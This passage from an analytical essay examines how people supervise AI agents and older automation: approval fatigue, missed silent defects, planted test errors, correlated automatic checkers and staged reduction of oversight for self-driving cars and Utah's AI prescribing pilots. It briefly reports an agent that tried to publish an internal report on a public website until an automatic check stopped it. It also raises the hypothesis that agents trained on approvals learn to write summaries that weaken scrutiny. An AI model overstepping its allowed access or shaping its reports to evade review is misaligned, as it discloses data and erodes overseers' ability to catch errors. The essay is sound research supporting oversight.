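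These individual cases from one laboratory show why checking the result may not be enough when the method matters, but they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. The researchers could recognise a bad method because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) makes the related point that a person can approve an output without understanding anything about it.

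### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, so people have to judge its actions as it works. They have more to review than they can take in, and they begin to approve things without much thought. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill and critical judgement that supervision needs. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that weaken scrutiny further.

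The step about overload has the most support from studies of agents themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi worked on that study too, so it is not entirely independent support. But Anthropic, a company with quite different interests, also found in an experiment that people approve dangerous actions when permission requests keep coming.

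The claim that people lose skill rests mostly on evidence from automation other than AI agents. This includes Bainbridge's work on industrial plants, automation experiments from the 1990s, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and the Polish colonoscopy study, in which a rise in workload could explain the result. None of these followed people who supervised agents for months or years. The experiment in which programmers learned a new library less well with AI help is closer to agent supervision, but it lasted about an hour.

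Some of the direct evidence even suggests that people don't lose skill by delegating to agents. In the experiment with silent defects, people who often delegated work to agents found as many defects as people who seldom did, and participants did better in the second half than in the first. But with 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss among heavy users, and an improvement within one session can't rule out a decline over years. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it looks like fading attention, which a break might restore, rather than lost skill.

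The last step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. They cite evidence that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, which makes the loop plausible. To test it, a developer would have to compare users' approvals with an independent check of the same work and see whether training on the approvals widened the gap between the two.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions they must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that these will help but still depend on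 someone having the time and ability to use them.

A third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on future advances and that people need to supervise today's agents. Their argument is about m, but q may be falling. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The total could therefore fall even if supervisors got worse, but nobody has measured both m and q over time.

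### Work that people can test and undo

The best reason to expect agents to be easier to supervise than aircraft or cars is that much of their work is reversible. A developer can run an agent's code on test cases before anyone uses it, run it again to find out what went wrong, and restore the previous version if necessary. In Anthropic's analysis of almost a million actions by agents built by its customers, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Eighty percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

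Anthropic's model made these classifications from single actions with limited context. The risk of an irreversible action is also higher over a whole job than for a single action. Sessions in the public logs averaged about 110 actions, so if 0.8 percent were irreversible, there would be nearly one per session. The true figure for programming is probably lower, since most edits to code are easy to reverse.

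Some harm can't be undone even when people notice it immediately. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. An automatic check stopped it. If the report had been published, deleting it would not have undone the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

Reversibility also helps only when someone notices the mistake. All the silent defects in "Looks Fine to Me" were easy to reverse, and participants still handed in most of them. Tests are also limited by the knowledge behind them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed Python functions, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When finding the bug required knowing what the code was for, detection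 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In one case, all five reviews criticised a harmless-looking assumption about sorting, overlooked the wrong method of calculation and declared the code correct. Five functions are too few to establish a general rate, but automatic reviewers can evidently miss the same mistakes as the people who rely on them.

### Agents compared with cockpits, cars and kilns

The differences between agents and older automation affect which of the earlier findings apply:

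| | Airliner | Car with driver assistance | Cement kiln | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to respond** | seconds to minutes | often a few seconds | minutes to hours | none for a command that has run; as long as needed for finished code |
| **Undoing a mistake** | often possible until a crash | often possible until a crash | partly; damage to the lining remains | usually possible for code, but not for leaks or sent messages |
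| **Feedback** | instruments and alarms | the driver can see the road | slow and indirect | tests and visible results, but often nothing for a silent defect |
| **Supervision** | two pilots for one aircraft | one driver for one car | operators who may also run other equipment | one person, sometimes for several agents |
| **Could the supervisor do the task?** | yes | yes | usually | not always |

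Research on takeover times applies least to AI agents, because a developer can wait until the next day to accept code, while a driver may have two seconds to react. Extra time seems to help, since participants in the silent-defect experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the amount of work still puts developers under time pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

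The finding that people miss more failures when they have other tasks to do probably applies well to people supervising AI agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agents working in parallel and checks on them when necessary. Each agent may also pass tasks to subagents, as happened at least once in 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions in the public logs. Of the developers surveyed, 58 percent found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

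People who supervise agents also miss silent failures, as Skitka's students did when their computer aid gave no alert. The miss rate in the programming experiment was 61 percent, but that rate may not apply to real work. Two of every six tasks in the experiment contained a silent defect, and such defects may be rarer in real work.

The biggest difference from earlier automation may be that supervisors of agents don't need to be able to do the work themselves. Pilots and drivers need a licence, while anyone can ask an agent to write a program. In the silent-defect experiment, the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced ones 57 percent. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether trained people lose their skill, but some supervisors of agents never had that skill.

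It is also harder to say whether agents reduce error when the user can't program, because that person has no error rate from working alone to compare with. Without an agent, they might have used a professional's program, which would probably have fewer defects, or had no program, which would avoid defects but leave the job undone.

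## Ways to reduce errors of supervision and handover

The three views differ on how much error automation removes, but all are consistent with the idea that the division of work between people and machines matters. Designers can help supervisors catch more of the system's errors (a lower m) and make fewer of their own (a lower n), or they can try to make the system good enough to work without a supervisor.

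*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) describes defences against error as a series of filters, each of which stops some errors and lets others through. A new filter can also cause errors, so any remedy should be judged by its effect on the total number. For example, when pilots read back their take-off clearance in detail, they catch some mistakes but crowd the radio frequency, which can cause others.

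Wiener also reports evidence against his own earlier suggestion that automation leaves fewer but more critical errors. In a simulator comparison, crews of the automated MD-88 and the older DC-9 did not differ significantly in the severity of their errors.

### Giving the task back for a while

In the early 1990s the US Navy funded research on adaptive automation, which can switch itself on or off or change how much of a task it does. According to *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), an outside event or a measurement of the pilot's workload or performance can trigger these changes. One use is to return a task to the person at intervals so that they stay familiar with it.

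Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions and much the same gauge-monitoring task as in the 1992 experiment. After 40 minutes, all the groups were detecting few of the automatic system's failures. One group then monitored the gauges manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group had no manual period. When the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

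The second version takes less of supervisors' time because it leaves attentive ones alone. But Hilburn's *Dynamic Decision Aiding* notes that the evidence for adaptive automation comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Ten minutes of monitoring the gauges may restore attention but not skill at diagnosis, which seems to fade faster than manual skill. Restoring diagnostic skill probably takes regular practice with unfamiliar failures.

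Manual work also has a price when the person errs more often than the machine. Take the invented figures from the first section, where the person errs once in 1,000 tasks and supervision spoils one good result in 10,000. Suppose the person now does a tenth of the tasks by hand:

| System's error rate (q) | Miss rate without manual work | Total | Miss rate with manual work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
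| 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.00064 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00024 |

Manual work cuts total errors by more than half with the poor system but increases them with the good one, even though the supervisor becomes more alert. When a machine is very reliable, it is better to practise in a simulator. Automation that returns tasks by itself also creates more handovers, and so more chances to be wrong about who is in control.

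A programmer could take the same approach by fixing some bugs without the agent. It is uncertain whether this would make them better at reviewing an agent's code, since reviewing code involves much more diagnosis than watching gauges.

### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

A car can check a driver's attention with a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera aimed at the face. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a warning, and it may slow down if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers' attention did lapse in the IIHS and MIT field trial and before the fatal Uber crash.

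The number of crashes that monitoring prevents is harder to estimate. After Tesla strengthened its attention controls, NHTSA listed 20 crashes, but we can't tell from them whether the change helped without knowing the mileage before and after it. Drivers may also learn to satisfy a weak monitor without watching the road, for example by resting a hand on the wheel. Frequent false warnings give them a reason to look for such tricks.

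Even a person who is watching can miss an error that is hard to see on the display. Wiener reprints a pilot's account of an approach to Atlanta. The captain turned a knob to set a heading and accidentally pushed it in, which made the autopilot hold the current heading instead of following the runway's radio beam. The aircraft drifted towards the parallel approach course, but the map display covered 20 miles, so the drift was too small to see. The pilot recommended a different display setting that would have made the drift obvious. Wiener calls displays that make errors obvious "error-evident".

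Better displays are probably more useful than attention monitoring for people who supervise AI agents. A program could easily flag a user who approves a command within half a second, but participants in the experiment with silent defects usually did some extra checking and still missed most of the defects. They needed help to see what was wrong. A display could, for instance, list every file an agent deleted and every message it sent, separately from the agent's own summary.

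### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by having the X-ray machine insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. Planted errors give supervisors feedback and a reason to expect an error. They also measure how often supervisors miss errors, which neither accident records nor disengagement reports can do.

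Suppose a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, so m is about 0.2. If the same supervisor caught 12 real errors in that time, we can estimate how many went unnoticed:

real errors ≈ 12 / (1 − 0.2) = 15, so about 3 were missed

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Planted errors that are too obvious make supervisors look better at catching errors than they are, and supervisors may learn to look only for the kinds of error that designers plant.

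Planted errors may help programmers. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed more defects after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of the improvement. The main drawbacks are the time spent on planted errors and the risk that a supervisor dismisses a real error as another test.

Anthropic's study of permission requests has shown that planting errors is technically feasible with agents. To test the user, a coding tool could occasionally replace a harmless command with a dangerous one, then explain the test after the user answers. The tool must refuse to run the dangerous command whatever the answer, so that the planted error can't do damage.

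### Asking for the person's judgement first

People who see a machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. If they record their own answer first, they can recheck the cases where the two answers differ. Suppose a person gets 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, an AI gets 5 percent wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They then disagree on 14 percent of questions and are both wrong on only 0.5 percent. The final error rate also depends on how well the person settles the disagreements, since someone who always defers to the AI will still get 5 percent of the questions wrong.

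The X-ray study used this order, but comparing readings before and after the feedback can't show how much the order protected people from the AI's mistakes.

Legal liability may affect whether doctors read a scan before seeing the AI's result. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes two experiments in which members of the public judged malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. This gives radiologists a reason to follow flags, including wrong ones. In the other, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent against one who had also read it beforehand.

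This method is slow, because the person has to do the whole task before the machine can help. Few people would write a program themselves just to check an agent's version, but a developer can write down what the program should produce for a few inputs before reading the agent's code. In the task with the ignored refunds, writing down the expected output for a charge and an equal refund would have supplied the right test.

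### A second automatic checker

An automatic checker doesn't get bored, and in Anthropic's experiment it missed far fewer dangerous commands than people did. It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of two checkers to find how often both fail, but that is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors and ρ is zero, both miss only 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent, so the second checker removes less than half of what the first one lets through.

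In Anthropic's experiment, people were more likely to miss a dangerous command if the automatic check had missed it too. They caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, but only 5 percent of those the check had missed. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise.

Two AI models can also fail together because they learned from much of the same text. If that text repeats a misconception, one model may write it and the other approve it. Similarly, if two driving systems both imitate people who habitually follow one second behind the car in front, the second system would not flag the first for following too closely. A second checker that imitates people is therefore least likely to catch systematic human errors.

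It helps if the checker works differently from the system it checks. Waymo's safety layer, for example, relies on rules that do not depend on how people usually drive. For software, a checker can run the program instead of reading it. But even a very different checker causes false alarms. If it wrongly stopped one safe action in 100, an average agent session of about 110 actions would have roughly one needless interruption. If a person had to resolve each one, approval fatigue could return.

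### Stopping without a takeover

Designers can also remove the sudden handover by making a car pull over by itself when it can't continue. Someone can then retrieve the car without hurrying, instead of taking over in an emergency. According to the California State Assembly's paper, California now requires manufacturers to describe how their cars reach a "minimal risk condition", and how a car without a driver will come to a controlled stop if it can't reach that condition.

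A stopped car can still endanger other people. The paper quotes San Francisco's transport authority, which told state regulators in 2023 that driverless cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours, often on streets with public transport. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise after complaints that inappropriate hard braking had led to rear-end collisions, and closed the case after a software recall. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A system that stops by itself also has to judge correctly when it is safe to move.

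California's new rules address some of these problems. Companies must report whether a stranded car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several that stopped together. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Neither requirement helps when a car fails to detect that it has a problem.

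Stopping is often less disruptive for AI agents than for cars. An agent that works on a separate copy of the files can stop at almost any point without affecting the original. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database should not stop halfway, so the safe place to stop is before the move begins.

### Removing the supervisor in stages

Regulators increasingly let companies reduce supervision in steps, as evidence about the system accumulates. California did not previously require a sequence of permits for self-driving cars. Since April 2026, a company has had to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing it without one, and for another 50,000 miles without a driver before commercial service (100,000 miles in total, according to Inside Global Tech). Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage. Companies must also submit a safety case, a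 structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

Utah is trying a similar approach with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), drawing on the company's own description, gives three stages:

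1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the system needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

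### What a clean record shows

How much can 100 or 500 cases without an error tell us? If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in N cases is (1 − r)ᴺ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/N

If an AI makes no errors in 100 cases, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 61 percent chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients.

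The rule also assumes that someone would notice every error. If reviewers miss a share m, then a record with no detected errors only bounds q(1 − m), so

q ≤ 3 / (N(1 − m))

If reviewers missed 61 percent of errors, as in the silent-defect experiment, finding none in 100 cases would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 8 percent. Physicians may well miss fewer errors in acne cases, but the upper bound on the error rate depends on their miss rate.

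The agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10 percent. But the AI isn't necessarily wrong when a physician disagrees with it. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in an earlier Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the prescription renewal decisions made by an AI from the company Doctronic, rising to 97 percent after a second physician's review. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been the first physician's. The figures come from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes, and the state has begun an independent review.

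We can apply the same rule to the miles driven by California's cars. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash gives an upper bound of about 60 injury crashes per million miles, 16 times the human benchmark of 3.77 that Waymo uses. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse than that benchmark, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 15 percent chance of getting through 50,000 miles without one.

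The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence of how the car would drive alone, because the safety driver prevents some crashes. Records of the driver's takeovers could provide some of the missing evidence, but California no longer collects reports of most takeovers that drivers initiate. The required mileage is therefore best understood as a minimum that keeps out untested cars, and most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

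### When to move up, and when to move back

How low the bound should be depends on how much harm an error does and how often people make the same error. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be enough for a program that detects sepsis and answered, "We don't know". Under the net-error standard, the first step would be to find out how often clinicians make errors in detecting sepsis. An error rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for acne creams, which a patient can usually stop using, but not for drugs that can cause lasting harm.

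Utah sets stricter targets for some systems. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's pilot, in which the AI must pass patients to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania. A physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance, and agreement between the physician and the AI must exceed 98 percent. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with a target of more than 99 percent, before the pilot moves to monthly samples.

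The stages can also hold a system back. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in November 2026, with a practitioner authorising every request. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had called for the pilot's immediate suspension, objecting that the state had not consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied, in part, that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician. This works only when the AI detects that a case is difficult, as with a car that stops itself.

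In later stages, a physician who reads a prescription after the patient has received it can limit the harm but can't prevent the error, and a 10 percent sample misses most errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. A physician reviewing 10 percent of them would find an error about once every ten months. Sampling can reveal a large decline in quality, but it is a poor way to catch single mistakes.

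A draft Utah law published on 24 November 2026 makes the same distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic, checking would not count as "meaningful review" if it covered only a sample, came after the output had reached the patient, or was done by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and the agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

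The draft would also make hospitals record which version of an AI tool they are running. This matters because an update may fix old errors and introduce new ones, so a company that changes its system after 400 clean cases can't simply add the next 100 to the same record.

It should therefore be possible to bring supervision back. California's DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also limit where and when the company runs its cars and how many it runs, or require a person in the car again. The company has to show that it has fixed the problem before the DMV lifts the restriction.

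An organisation could treat AI agents in the same way, with separate stages for different kinds of action. To show that an agent runs a destructive command less than once in 10,000 actions, the organisation would need to observe about 30,000 actions without one, or roughly 270 sessions of average length. It would probably need more, because actions within a session resemble one another. It couldn't rely on users' approvals to establish that those actions were safe, since people approve so many dangerous commands without noticing. Someone would have to check the actions independently, and the organisation could keep requiring approval for the few irreversible ones.
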